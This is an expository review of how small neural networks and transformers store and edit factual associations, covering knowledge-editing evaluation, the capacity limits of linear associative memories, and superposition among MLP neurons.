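# Storing and editing facts in small neural networks, and what this shows about large language models

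## Facts, edits and why small networks are used to study them

Knowledge editing is the practice of changing a trained neural network so that it gives a new answer for chosen facts and otherwise behaves as before. Most practical interest in it concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which pick up many facts as they learn to predict text. Some of those facts are wrong from the start and others go out of date. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, give the cost and slowness of retraining as the reason to look for a cheaper method. Several editing methods reliably make the network give the new answer. It is harder to establish how they affect the rest of the network, because nobody has a list of everything a large language model learned.

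Some researchers therefore work with small networks. These range from a single matrix of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to transformers with tens of millions of weights. Most language models are transformers. The researchers make up the facts, train the network on nothing else, change one fact and check the others. Whether the results hold in models with billions of weights is still partly an open question.

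### Facts and tables

In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Germany, Chancellor, Friedrich Merz), an example from Iofinova and Alistarh's *Behemoth* (2026). The network receives the first two items and must supply the third. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) expresses this as a function that maps each pair of subject and relation to exactly one answer. This definition leaves out much ordinary knowledge, including relations with several right answers, such as the official languages of Switzerland. A triple also has a direction. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, report that an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change the reversed sentence, so changing both takes two edits.

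Many triples together make a table, in which each row is a subject, each column a relation and each cell an object.

| Subject | Employer | City of birth | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | Acme Corp | Leeds | chemistry |
| Omar | Norvell Ltd | Cairo | law |
| Ines | Acme Corp | Porto | law |

A table with N subjects and R relations holds N × R facts. In the simplest experiments, researchers fill each cell at random, so no cell helps to predict another and the network has to memorise them all. If each cell has 400 possible objects, as in Iofinova and Alistarh's basic tables, a guess has a 1 in 400 chance of being right, so high accuracy is good evidence that the network has stored the table.

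### How a transformer completes a fact

A transformer receives text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that training has assigned to that token, and adds information about the token's position. From then on there is one vector at each position, and the network passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has two parts, attention and an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron), and both work by addition:

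new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. In a language model, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get the strength of each neuron's response, suppresses the weak responses, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get a new vector, which it adds to the position's vector.

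Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, traces how a network completes the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". Attention copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The MLP layers there combine the two names into one feature for the person, and that feature triggers weights that add "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" to the vector. Attention then carries this information to the last position, "plays". The network scores every token in its vocabulary against the final vector there and converts the scores into probabilities. "Basketball" gets the highest probability. The fact must be stored in the weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next, because the vectors last only while the prompt is being processed.

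Beckmann presents this as an idealised case, but its main points have experimental support. Meng and colleagues ran 1,000 factual prompts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one vector at a time to its value without the noise. Restoring a single vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6.

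This has become the standard account of recall, but Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, note that later work has found several mechanisms, at several positions, whose contributions add up. Attention can retrieve facts as well as move them. Embeddings can also store facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers in which each subject's embedding already contained its answers, and the MLP layer only selected the one that matched the relation. Storage in the MLP layers is therefore a reasonable first assumption about a transformer, but it needs checking in each case.

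### Editing and its three tests

*A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) defines an edit by a prompt and a desired answer that the network does not yet give. The minimum condition for success is that the changed network gives that answer. But a network that gave that answer to every prompt would also meet this condition, so researchers add others.

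*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model outputs the Illinois Institute of Technology as Watts Humphrey's workplace. The edit is meant to change this answer to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

- Efficacy: the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt, "Where does Watts Humphrey work?"
- Generalisation: it gives the new answer to rephrasings, such as "Who is Watts Humphrey's employer?"
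- Specificity: facts unrelated to the edit stay as they were. If Mike also works at the Illinois Institute of Technology, the model should still place him there.

Other authors call the same properties reliability, generality and locality. Mazzia and colleagues add a fourth, efficiency, which they say academic work tends to neglect. The first three are still the usual tests, and *MetaKE* (2026) calls them the "standard triad".

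An editing method can do well on one test and badly on another. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL by plain fine-tuning (a little further training on the new fact), efficacy was 100% and generalisation 87.9%, but the success rate on questions about neighbouring subjects, which shared the old answer, fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. Limiting how far each weight could move raised that rate to 70.3% but cut generalisation to 48.7%. These tests compare only the old and new answers, and the model succeeds if it gives the right one a higher probability. Other studies require the right answer to be more probable than every alternative, which is harder, so their percentages are not comparable with these.

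None of the three tests covers implied facts, which should change along with the edited fact. If Humphrey now works in Massachusetts, his city of work is no longer Chicago. A question about the city is neither a rephrasing of the edited prompt nor unrelated to it, so a method can pass all three tests even if the edited network still answers "Chicago".

Retraining, unlike editing, means a new training run on corrected data. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, puts the cost of one run at about $100,000 for a model with 8 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens of text, which is expensive if the only change is one fact, such as a person's employer. Fine-tuning falls between editing and retraining, and counts as editing when it targets particular facts.

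An alternative that takes less computation is to supply the new fact in the prompt, either by hand or through a search system. This doesn't change the weights, so the model can return to the old answer as soon as the fact is missing from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues call such retrieval a temporary solution and say the retrieved text often contains irrelevant material that misleads the model. They still count supplying facts in the prompt as one family of editing methods. A narrower definition, which counts only changes to the weights or to a memory attached to the network, suits a study of storage better because a prompt changes neither.

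### What a small network offers

Experimenters estimate the damage an edit does to a large model from a sample of questions, and the estimate depends heavily on which questions they use. A common source is zsRE, a collection of factual questions. Meng and colleagues tested seven editing procedures on it, with one unrelated question for each of 10,000 edits. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly before editing, and between 23.2% and 24.9% afterwards, depending on the procedure. By this measure, plain fine-tuning caused a loss of one percentage point, compared with nearly 38 on the questions about neighbouring subjects. Meng and colleagues concluded that the zsRE score is insensitive to damage because its questions are drawn from a huge space of possible facts, while editing mostly harms facts about related subjects.

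The reference answers can also differ from what the model said before the edit. Liu and colleagues put 2,000 of the zsRE specificity questions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, before making any edit. Its answers agreed with the reference answers in only about 33% of cases. In the other two thirds, the test was checking for damage to knowledge the model had never shown. Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's outputs before and after the edit, without reference answers. This avoids the mismatch, but someone still has to choose the questions.

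Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, try to avoid relying on a particular choice of test questions. They add random noise to a prompt's embeddings, which produces inputs close to the edited fact without anyone having to write them. Several methods with strong benchmark scores changed the model's internal vectors considerably on these inputs. This is a useful warning, but a noisy embedding does not represent any particular fact, so a changed vector does not by itself mean that the model has lost a fact.

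Small networks largely avoid these problems. The experimenter knows every fact the network was taught and can query each one before and after an edit. Iofinova and Alistarh's basic table has 120,000 subjects and six relations, which makes 720,000 facts. They also gave each token only one role, so a token used in a person's name is never used in a company's name. Because the data are artificial, an experimenter can also build in a regularity, such as a second relation that always follows the first, and test whether an edit to one carries over to the other.

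Small networks are also quick to train and edit. Iofinova and Alistarh trained a transformer with 31 million weights to over 95% accuracy in 24 hours on a single graphics card, and could then edit a fact by fine-tuning in minutes. This let them try every combination of the network's six blocks, changing the MLP layers, the attention layers or both, for a total of 189 settings for each kind of edit. Few groups have the computing resources for as many repetitions on a large model they had trained themselves. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, add that a controlled task helps to separate an editing method's failures from those of the model being edited.

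### The price

The data used to train small networks resemble language only loosely, as Iofinova and Alistarh say of their own data. Their sentences follow a fixed pattern with a few filler tokens. In their basic table, every fact is independent of the others and appears equally often. Real text repeats some facts many times and mentions others once, words them in many ways, and mixes them with other material. If the training data contain only one wording of a fact, researchers cannot test whether an edit generalises to other wordings. A network trained only on triples also has no skill in arithmetic or translation that an edit might harm.

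How much this matters seems to depend on the question. The best recent evidence in favour of small models comes from Allen-Zhu, who used artificial tasks and networks of under 100 million weights to make predictions, then tested them by training 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion weights on real text. The predictions largely held. Each small run cost between 100 and 1,000 times less than a large one, and the artificial tasks revealed differences that were mostly hidden in a shorter run on real text at 1.3 billion weights. But the predictions were about which network designs learn better, so they do not show whether findings about editing also hold in larger models. Each of those findings has to be checked separately, as Nishi and colleagues did for theirs with follow-up tests on pretrained models.

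### Three kinds of task

In the simplest task, each key is paired with one random value, and there are no relations. This task is simple enough for exact mathematical analysis, and a single matrix can perform it.

Tables of random facts add relations, so one subject has several objects and the network must use both the subject and the relation in the prompt to find the right one.

In a graph of linked facts, the object of one fact is the subject of another, so following the links can lead to facts that the training data may not state. Nishi and colleagues arrange 2,048 entities in rings. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues train a transformer to memorise the individual links of a graph, then test it on complete paths that were not in its training data.

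Researchers can use tasks like these to work out how a network stores its facts and what an edit does to that store, including the parts nobody meant to change. Only tests on large language models can show which of the findings carry over to them.

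## How one weight matrix stores pairs

A linear associative memory is a single matrix that stores pairs of keys and values. It is far simpler than a transformer, but a transformer's layers consist largely of matrices like it. Mathematicians can work out how many pairs the matrix can hold and what goes wrong when there are too many.

Each pair consists of a key and a value, both vectors of d numbers. The key represents the question, for example "France" and "capital" combined, and the value represents the answer, "Paris".

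### Storing a pair and looking it up

To store a pair, multiply every number in the value by every number in the key. The products fill a table with d rows and d columns, known as the outer product of the two vectors. The memory W is the sum of the outer products of all n pairs:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

Here k is a key, v is a value, and the raised T marks a vector written as a row. All the pairs share each of the d² weights.

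To look up a key, multiply W by it. For the first key this gives

Wk₁ = v₁(k₁·k₁) + v₂(k₂·k₁) + … + vₙ(kₙ·k₁)

The dot is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds the results to measure how much the vectors overlap. If each key has length 1, then k₁·k₁ = 1 and the first term is exactly the right value. The other terms are cross-talk, which adds every other stored value to the output in proportion to the overlap between its key and k₁. For the same reason, editing one pair can disturb others.

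Because of cross-talk, the output rarely equals any stored value, so a final step takes the dot product of the output with every possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score. Language models choose their next token in much the same way. The decoding margin is the right answer's score minus the highest score among the wrong answers. The lookup succeeds whenever this margin is positive, however much cross-talk there is.

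Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, trace this construction to the "correlation matrix memory" that Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972. James Anderson published a similar memory the same year. John Hopfield's 1982 network is better known, but its task is harder. It stores patterns of N units, each set to +1 or −1, and each pattern is its own key and value. The network starts near a stored pattern and updates its units until they settle, ideally on that pattern. The stored patterns are meant to be the low points of an energy function. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) explains that if too many patterns are stored, the low points no longer match them.

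A Hopfield network with N units is usually estimated to hold about 0.14N patterns if a few wrong units are acceptable. For perfect recovery, *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016) gives N/(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. With 256 units, the first estimate gives about 36 patterns and the second about 23. A linear associative memory with a matrix of the same size can hold thousands of pairs. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* attributes the difference to how the output is used. A linear associative memory only has to score the right answer above the others on a fixed list, while a Hopfield network has to reproduce the whole pattern.

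### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the key k₁ = (1, 0) is paired with the value A = (1, 0), and the key k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with the value B = (0, 1). The outer product of A and k₁ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The outer product of B and k₂ has rows (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The sum of the two products, W, has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

Looking up k₁ gives the output (1.0, 0.6), so A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.6. Looking up k₂ gives (0.6, 1.0), which reverses the scores. The higher-scoring answer is right in both cases. The keys' overlap of 0.6 produces cross-talk of 0.6, which leaves a decoding margin of 0.4.

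A third pair can use up that margin. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) illustrates interference with three pairs, where the third makes the first key return the second key's answer. The same thing happens here after adding the key k₃ = (0.8, −0.6) with the value C = (−0.6, 0.8). The rows of W become (0.52, 0.36) and (1.24, 0.32), and k₁ now returns B, although its own outer product is unchanged. The new key k₃ also fails to return C. Only k₂ still returns the correct value, because it has no overlap with k₃.

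These failures come from the way the matrix was built. Another matrix, with the rows (1, 6) and (0, 8), gets all three pairs right:

| Key | Right answer | Scores of A, B and C with the sum of outer products | Scores of A, B and C with the other matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | A | 0.52, 1.24, 0.68 | 1.00, 0.00, −0.60 |
| k₂ | B | 0.60, 1.00, 0.44 | 5.40, 6.40, 1.88 |
| k₃ | C | 0.20, 0.80, 0.52 | −2.80, −4.80, −2.16 |

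The capacity of a matrix therefore depends on how its weights are chosen, and the plain sum of outer products isn't the best choice.

### How many pairs fit

Cross-talk disappears if the keys are orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is zero. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d such vectors, so a memory with orthogonal keys holds only d pairs. Storing more pairs requires keys that overlap, which is called superposition. It works because the same space has room for far more vectors that are nearly orthogonal. Cabannes and colleagues prove a bound which implies that 256 dimensions have room for 4,000 vectors of length 1 with no overlap above 0.36.

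But even small overlaps add up. Suppose the n keys and n values are random vectors with length close to 1, and no two keys share a value. The dot product of two unrelated vectors is then equally likely to be positive or negative, and its typical size is 1/√d. When we look up one key and score one wrong answer, almost every stored pair contributes the product of two such dot products, one between keys and one between values, which has a size of about 1/d. Because their signs are random, the n contributions partly cancel, and their total has a typical size of √n/d.

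The right answer scores about 1, so a typical wrong answer is no threat until n approaches d². But the lookup fails if even one wrong answer scores higher than the right one. The largest of n normally distributed scores is about √(2 ln n) times their typical size, which makes the highest wrong score about √(2n ln n)/d. It reaches 1 when

d² = 2n ln n

For d = 256, the matrix has 65,536 weights and the formula gives about 3,950 pairs, or one for every 17 weights. A typical wrong score is 0.25, and the largest of nearly 4,000 is about four times that. Identifying one answer among 3,950 takes about 12 bits, so the memory holds roughly 0.7 bits per weight.

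This argument treats the scores as independent, which they are not, but Barnfield and colleagues prove that the formula is exact in the limit of large n and d. If d² exceeds 2n ln n by any fixed percentage, the probability that some matrix retrieves every pair approaches 1. If d² is below 2n ln n by any fixed percentage, no matrix retrieves every pair, even one built with full knowledge of the pairs.

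To prove that no matrix works when there are too many pairs, Barnfield and colleagues write each requirement ("for this key, the right answer must score higher than that wrong one") as a linear inequality in the weights. They can then multiply a large set of these inequalities by positive numbers so that the left-hand sides add up to zero. A matrix that met all the requirements would make the same sum positive, so it cannot exist. In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) independently derived the same threshold using statistical physics, for a simplified memory in which each key has its own list of wrong answers.

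At practical sizes the formula is too pessimistic. The factor √(2 ln n) overstates how large the highest wrong score gets: among 4,000 normally distributed scores, the largest is typically about 3.6 times the usual size, compared with 4.1 by the formula. The error shrinks only slowly as n grows. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a more accurate version:

d² = n(2 ln n − 3 ln ln n)

For d = 256 this gives about 6,000 pairs instead of 3,950. The correction comes from a simpler model and has not been proved for the real one, but it agrees well with experiment. Barnfield and colleagues trained memories of seven sizes and fitted a coefficient of −2.97 for ln ln n. Giorlandino and colleagues also found that trained memories of up to 512 dimensions held more pairs than the leading formula allows.

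Giorlandino and colleagues then studied matrices of lower rank, whose outputs are confined to fewer than d independent directions. Such matrices arise when a network multiplies two smaller matrices, as attention layers do. A matrix of half the full rank still keeps about 92% of the capacity, and one of a quarter of the full rank keeps about 62%. The researchers prove that these capacities can be reached, but it is not yet known whether a low-rank matrix could do better in the original problem.

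### What training adds to the plain sum

The threshold of 2n ln n applies to the best possible matrix. For the plain sum of outer products, Barnfield and colleagues prove that d² above 8n ln n is enough to store n pairs, which for d = 256 means about 1,160 pairs. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* had earlier proved that a constant times n(ln n)⁴ is enough. This earlier result established that capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of weights, but it was too loose to predict how many pairs a matrix can store, because for 4,000 pairs (ln n)⁴ is about 570 times ln n.

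The constant is 8 because, in the plain sum, the right scores vary as well as the wrong ones. Cross-talk moves both by about √n/d, so the gap between a right score and a wrong one varies by about √(2n)/d around an average of 1. All of the roughly n² gaps must be positive. The smallest of n² normally distributed gaps falls below the average by √(4 ln n) times the typical variation, which is √(2n)/d × √(4 ln n) = √(8n ln n)/d.

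Between the two thresholds, the plain sum still gives the right answer for nearly all keys and fails on a few. Barnfield and colleagues use this to construct a matrix that reaches the better threshold. They store all the pairs as a plain sum in most of the dimensions and reserve a small share of the dimensions for extra outer products that raise the margins of the failing keys.

Training achieves something similar without a separate repair step. Giorlandino and colleagues compared the scores in trained memories with those in plain sums. The wrong scores followed the same bell curve in both. Training had moved the right scores to just above the usual maximum of the wrong scores, with much less variation between keys. In plain sums, some right scores are higher than they need to be while others are too low.

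The plain sum is the result of a single training step on a simple loss. Cabannes and colleagues show that under the loss language models usually train on, each later step of training on a pair adds, to a good approximation, that pair's outer product to W again, multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives to the right answer. A pair that the network already predicts well therefore adds almost nothing to W.

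The size of the training steps matters when the matrix has little room. Cabannes and colleagues trained a memory with d = 5 on ten keys. Large steps stored a missing pair at once but risked erasing others. Small steps did little damage, but rare pairs did not appear often enough to be stored. Fine-tuning a network on one new fact involves the same trade-off.

### When many keys share an answer

So far every key has had its own answer, but different facts often have the same answer. In Iofinova and Alistarh's basic table, for example, about 300 subjects share each possible object of a relation. Sharing answers can sharply reduce the capacity of a single matrix.

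In the derivation above, a stored pair contributed only about 1/d to a wrong answer's score, because the contribution depended on two chance overlaps, one between keys and one between values. If the pair's value is that wrong answer, the values overlap completely and the contribution rises to about 1/√d. When every key has a different answer, only one pair contributes this much to any given wrong answer's score. When n keys share M answers equally, n/M pairs do, and their combined cross-talk is about √(n/(Md)).

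With 1,000 keys and d = 256, a wrong answer typically scores about 0.12 if each key has its own answer. If the keys share five answers, a wrong answer scores about 0.88, nearly as high as the right one. Cabannes and colleagues conclude that with random embeddings and a fixed number of answers, a sum of outer products stores at most about d pairs, compared with nearly d² when each key has its own answer.

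Training helps but cannot remove the limit. The scores of M answers depend on W only through M × d numbers, one for each combination of answer and dimension. With five answers and 256 dimensions, only 1,280 numbers affect the scores, although the matrix has 65,536 weights.

The limit applies only when the keys are fixed. When Cabannes and colleagues also trained the embeddings, two dimensions were enough to match 100 keys to five answers without error. Training had moved each key towards its answer, so the embeddings, rather than the matrix, stored most of the information. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same kind of storage in small transformers. Cabannes and colleagues consider this extreme solution unrealistic for a large network, where many matrices use the same embedding and must map it to different answers.

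All these capacity figures also assume random keys, but a language model's keys for related subjects tend to be similar, which increases the cross-talk between them.

### Frequent and rare pairs

When a memory cannot hold every pair, its error depends on which pairs it keeps. In text, a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. Cabannes and colleagues model this with a Zipf law, in which the frequency of the x-th most common pair is proportional to 1/x^α. They measure error as the chance of a wrong answer when keys are drawn at these frequencies, and compare several ways of weighting the outer products in the sum. The embeddings are random and some answer is always correct for a fixed share of the keys, so the matrix can store about d pairs.

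Giving every pair the same weight works well if they all fit in the matrix, but otherwise cross-talk causes errors in common and rare pairs alike. In a test with 100 keys, the error stayed high until d reached about 100 and then fell quickly towards zero.

Weighting each pair by its frequency preserves the common pairs but stores them more strongly than necessary. For α = 2, the error then falls in proportion to d^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many dimensions. A better method is to store roughly the d most frequent pairs with equal weight and leave out the rest. The error then falls in proportion to 1/d, so doubling the dimensions halves it. Cabannes and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no other weighting does better with random embeddings.

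The amount of training data imposes a separate limit, since a memory cannot store a pair that never appeared in training. For α = 2, this adds an error proportional to 1/√T after T training examples, and adding dimensions does not reduce this error.

Real training falls between these methods. One step on a very large batch of examples adds each pair in proportion to its frequency. Many small steps bring the weights closer to equal, because the factor 1 − p shrinks once a pair is well stored. Cabannes and colleagues found that Adam, a training method common for language models, also helped even out the weights.

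### What survives past the threshold

When 2n ln n exceeds d², no matrix can give the right answer for every key, but the right answers usually stay close to the top of the ranking. Barnfield and colleagues study memories in which n is a fixed fraction of d², which is well past this threshold when d is large. One of their cases, n = 0.28d², would mean about 18,350 pairs for d = 256, roughly three times as many as even the corrected formula allows.

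The theory implies that, with the plain sum, the right answer still outscores 97% of the wrong ones for half the keys. For about one key in 100, however, it outscores at most a third of them.

Barnfield and colleagues also trained memories for this easier goal, using a loss that compares the right answer's score with the average of the highest wrong scores instead of the single highest. At the same load, their theory predicts that a memory trained this way scores the right answer above about 94.6% of the wrong ones for almost every key, and simulations closely matched the prediction. With 18,350 possible answers, the right one would be among the top 1,000 or so. That ranking is no use if the memory has to answer on its own, but in a transformer the matrix's output is only an intermediate result, and later layers can still pick out the right answer from those near the top.

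## How neurons and small transformers store facts

An MLP layer can reduce the cross-talk that limits a single matrix, because its neurons suppress weak responses. This lets the layer hold more facts, but makes it harder to see how they are stored. Researchers first looked for facts in individual neurons, and some now treat the whole layer as one memory.

### One neuron per fact

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) starts from the formula for an MLP layer, which some researchers call a feed-forward layer. If neuron i has input weights kᵢ and output weights vᵢ, a layer with m neurons computes

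output = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₘ)vₘ

Here x is the incoming vector and f suppresses weak responses. This formula is almost exactly the one for a memory with m keys and m values. The paper conjectures that each neuron's input weights detect a pattern in the text, and its output weights represent the tokens that follow that pattern.

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) applied the idea to individual facts, using a method to find the neurons that express a given fact. Suppressing these neurons weakened the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it. The tests used only fill-in-the-blank prompts and largely did not examine how neurons interact. The results are good evidence that certain neurons take part in recalling a fact, but not that any of them is used for only that fact.

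Reserving a neuron for each fact would waste most of the weights. With vectors of 256 numbers, a neuron has 256 input weights and 256 output weights, so each fact would use 512 weights. The best single 256-by-256 matrix needs about 17 weights per fact.

The case for reading neurons one at a time has recently gained some support. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire examined 500 randomly chosen neurons from the 307,200 in GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata judged that about 70% of the sample had one main meaning, but in 2023 had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. *I Can See Everything* quotes a figure of roughly 90% for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately, but warns that the 1.7% and the 90% are not comparable. Neel Nanda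 of Google DeepMind objected that researchers who understand part of what a neuron does will still struggle to guarantee a complete picture.

A neuron with one main meaning also doesn't necessarily store only one fact. A neuron that responds to basketball, for example, could help to recall the sport of every basketball player. If each neuron in GPT-2 XL's MLP layers held a single fact, those layers could hold at most 307,200 facts, but Iofinova and Alistarh's transformer, which is about 50 times smaller, learned most of a table of 720,000 facts.

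### Eight athletes and six neurons

A small recognition task makes it easy to see how neurons can share facts. The network receives a first name and a last name and must determine whether they belong to the same famous athlete. There are eight athletes, including Babe Ruth, Peyton Manning and Michael Jordan. Each name has its own input, which is 1 if the name is present and 0 if not.

Researchers first solved the task by hand with six neurons. Each neuron covers four athletes. It counts how many of the two names belong to those athletes, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive, so its output is 1 if both names belong to its athletes and 0 otherwise. Three neurons cover each athlete, and no two athletes have the same three. The network adds up the six outputs, subtracts 2.5, and accepts the pair if the result is above zero.

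| Neuron | Peyton Manning (true) | Peyton Ruth (false) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |
| 2 | 0 + 0 − 1, output 0 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 3 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |
| 4 | 0 + 0 − 1, output 0 | 0 + 0 − 1, output 0 |
| 5 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| 6 | 0 + 0 − 1, output 0 | 0 + 0 − 1, output 0 |
| Total minus 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The design gives each athlete a three-digit binary number. Neurons 1 to 3 each cover the athletes with a 1 in one of the digits, and neurons 4 to 6 do the same for 0s. Two different athletes share at most two neurons, so a false pair never scores above −0.5. With 64 athletes, the design needs six digits and 12 neurons. The number of weights falls less than the number of neurons, because every neuron needs an input weight for every name.

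This is superposition among neurons, in which each neuron helps store several facts and each fact depends on several neurons. Switching off neuron 1 would lower the score of each of its four athletes to −0.5, so the network would forget all four facts. An experimenter who tested only Peyton Manning might wrongly conclude that neuron 1 was used only for him.

Two neurons can also solve the problem. Each first name gets a different number, and the matching last name gets its negative, for example +1 for Babe and −1 for Ruth, and +2 for Peyton and −2 for Manning. The numbers for a true pair add up to zero, as in Peyton Manning (2 − 2 = 0), while Peyton Ruth gives 2 − 1 = 1. One neuron responds if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative, and any response counts against the pair. This works for any number of athletes, as long as no first or last name belongs to two athletes.

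The two-neuron network uses fewer neurons by storing the information in more precise weights. With 1,000 athletes numbered from 1 to 1,000, some false pairs differ from a true one by only 1, so the largest weights must be accurate to about 0.1%. In a two-neuron network for the original task, random noise of about 10% of each weight's size lowered accuracy, although further training restored it. The two-neuron network also outputs zero for every true pair, so later layers could use it to check whether a pair is true but not to look up Manning's team. In the six-neuron network, the pattern of active neurons still identifies the athlete.

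When the researchers trained a network with six neurons on the eight facts in this task, it combined the two methods. A couple of neurons added to the score of true pairs, as in the six-neuron design. Others formed pairs that responded to mismatched names, as in the two-neuron design.

### A table of random bits

*Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* uses a larger task of the same kind. The facts form a square table filled at random with zeros and ones. The network receives a row and a column, adds their embeddings, passes the sum through one MLP layer and must output the bit in that cell.

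Neurons can divide up such a table between them. Suppose the rows are 111, 010 and 101. One neuron responds to rows 1 and 3 in columns 1 and 3, covering four cells. Another responds to rows 1 and 2 in column 2, covering two more. Together they cover exactly the six cells that contain a 1. Each neuron contributes a simple pattern, and the patterns add up to the right answers. Trained networks are messier, with fractional and negative contributions, but the report's author thinks they work in essentially the same way.

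With fixed random embeddings and about as many neurons as embedding dimensions, trained networks stored about 2 bits per parameter (a trained number, usually a weight). At that rate, a table with 100 rows and 100 columns needs about 5,000 parameters. The best design the author could work out by hand stored 1.58 bits per parameter. The picture of overlapping patterns therefore explains much of the storage, but the trained networks used their weights more efficiently than this design.

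### An MLP is an associative memory over transformed keys

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *MLPs are Hebbians* that any MLP is equivalent to a Hebbian memory if each key is transformed first. A Hebbian memory is the plain sum of outer products that Kohonen studied, so the whole layer can be described with the mathematics of a single matrix.

For an input x, write φ(x) for the list of the m neurons' outputs. This is the transformed key. The last matrix in the layer, B, turns it into the final output, so MLP(x) = Bφ(x). Now take F facts with keys k₁ to k_F, and let yᵢ be the layer's output for key kᵢ. Then for any input z

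MLP(z) = (1/F) × [y₁K(k₁, z) + y₂K(k₂, z) + … + y_F K(k_F, z)]

K measures how similar two keys are after the transformation:

K(x, z) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(z)

Σ is the average of the outer products φ(kᵢ)φ(kᵢ)ᵀ, and multiplying by its inverse corrects for directions that many transformed keys share. Since yᵢ = Bφ(kᵢ), the average of yᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ is BΣ, and multiplying this by Σ⁻¹ gives B. The inverse exists only if there are at least as many facts as neurons.

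The equation holds for every MLP, even one with random weights, so it is not evidence about what training does. Its use is that it splits the decoding margin into two parts. Suppose fact i has the value vᵢ, and vⱼ is a wrong answer. If the memory stores the values themselves, the margin is

(vᵢ − vⱼ)·vᵢ × K(kᵢ, kᵢ) + the sum over all other facts t of (vᵢ − vⱼ)·vₜ × K(kₜ, kᵢ)

The first part is the signal from the fact itself, and the sum is the cross-talk from the others.

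Garcia and colleagues then construct a layer that keeps the cross-talk small. Each neuron takes two random weighted sums of the key's entries and multiplies them. The overlap between two keys' lists of neuron outputs is roughly the square of the overlap between the keys themselves. A key's overlap with itself stays at 1, while a chance overlap of 0.06 between different keys falls to about 0.004, plus some random error that shrinks as neurons are added. The last matrix is a plain sum of outer products between the values and the transformed keys.

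With random keys and values, the cross-talk adds up as it does in a single matrix, except that the overlap between two transformed keys is typically about 1/√m instead of 1/√d. F facts therefore contribute about √(F/(md)). Allowing for the worst case among all the facts and wrong answers gives

smallest margin ≥ 1 − C√(F log F/(md))

where C is a constant. Extra neurons therefore add capacity without lengthening the vectors that the rest of the network uses. They would add nothing without the nonlinear step, because multiplying the matrices together would give a single d × d matrix.

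The margin stays positive if md is at least a constant times F log F, so about F log F weights can store F facts. No scheme can improve on that rate if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, because each fact takes log₂ F bits. At limited precision, the construction's total number of bits exceeds the minimum by a further logarithmic factor.

Garcia and colleagues extend the bound to clustered embeddings, such as those of language models. They add factors for how crowded the keys are, how crowded the values are, and whether facts with similar keys also have similar values. The number of weights grows with the square of these factors, so doubling the crowding of the keys quadruples the number of weights. In tests on artificial embeddings, the bound closely tracked the measured margins.

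### Why the margin must be well above zero

An MLP layer inside a transformer receives an inexact key, because attention has to collect the key from the surrounding text and picks up some irrelevant information with it. If the right answer scores only 0.01 higher than the next-best answer, a small error in the key can put a wrong answer ahead.

Garcia and colleagues tested this with sequences that contain one key among irrelevant tokens. They trained an attention-only transformer block, froze it, and inserted separately trained MLP layers of different widths. A layer had stored every fact as soon as its smallest margin was positive, but the transformer's accuracy remained lower until that margin was clearly above zero. The largest error in the key also grew with the number of irrelevant tokens.

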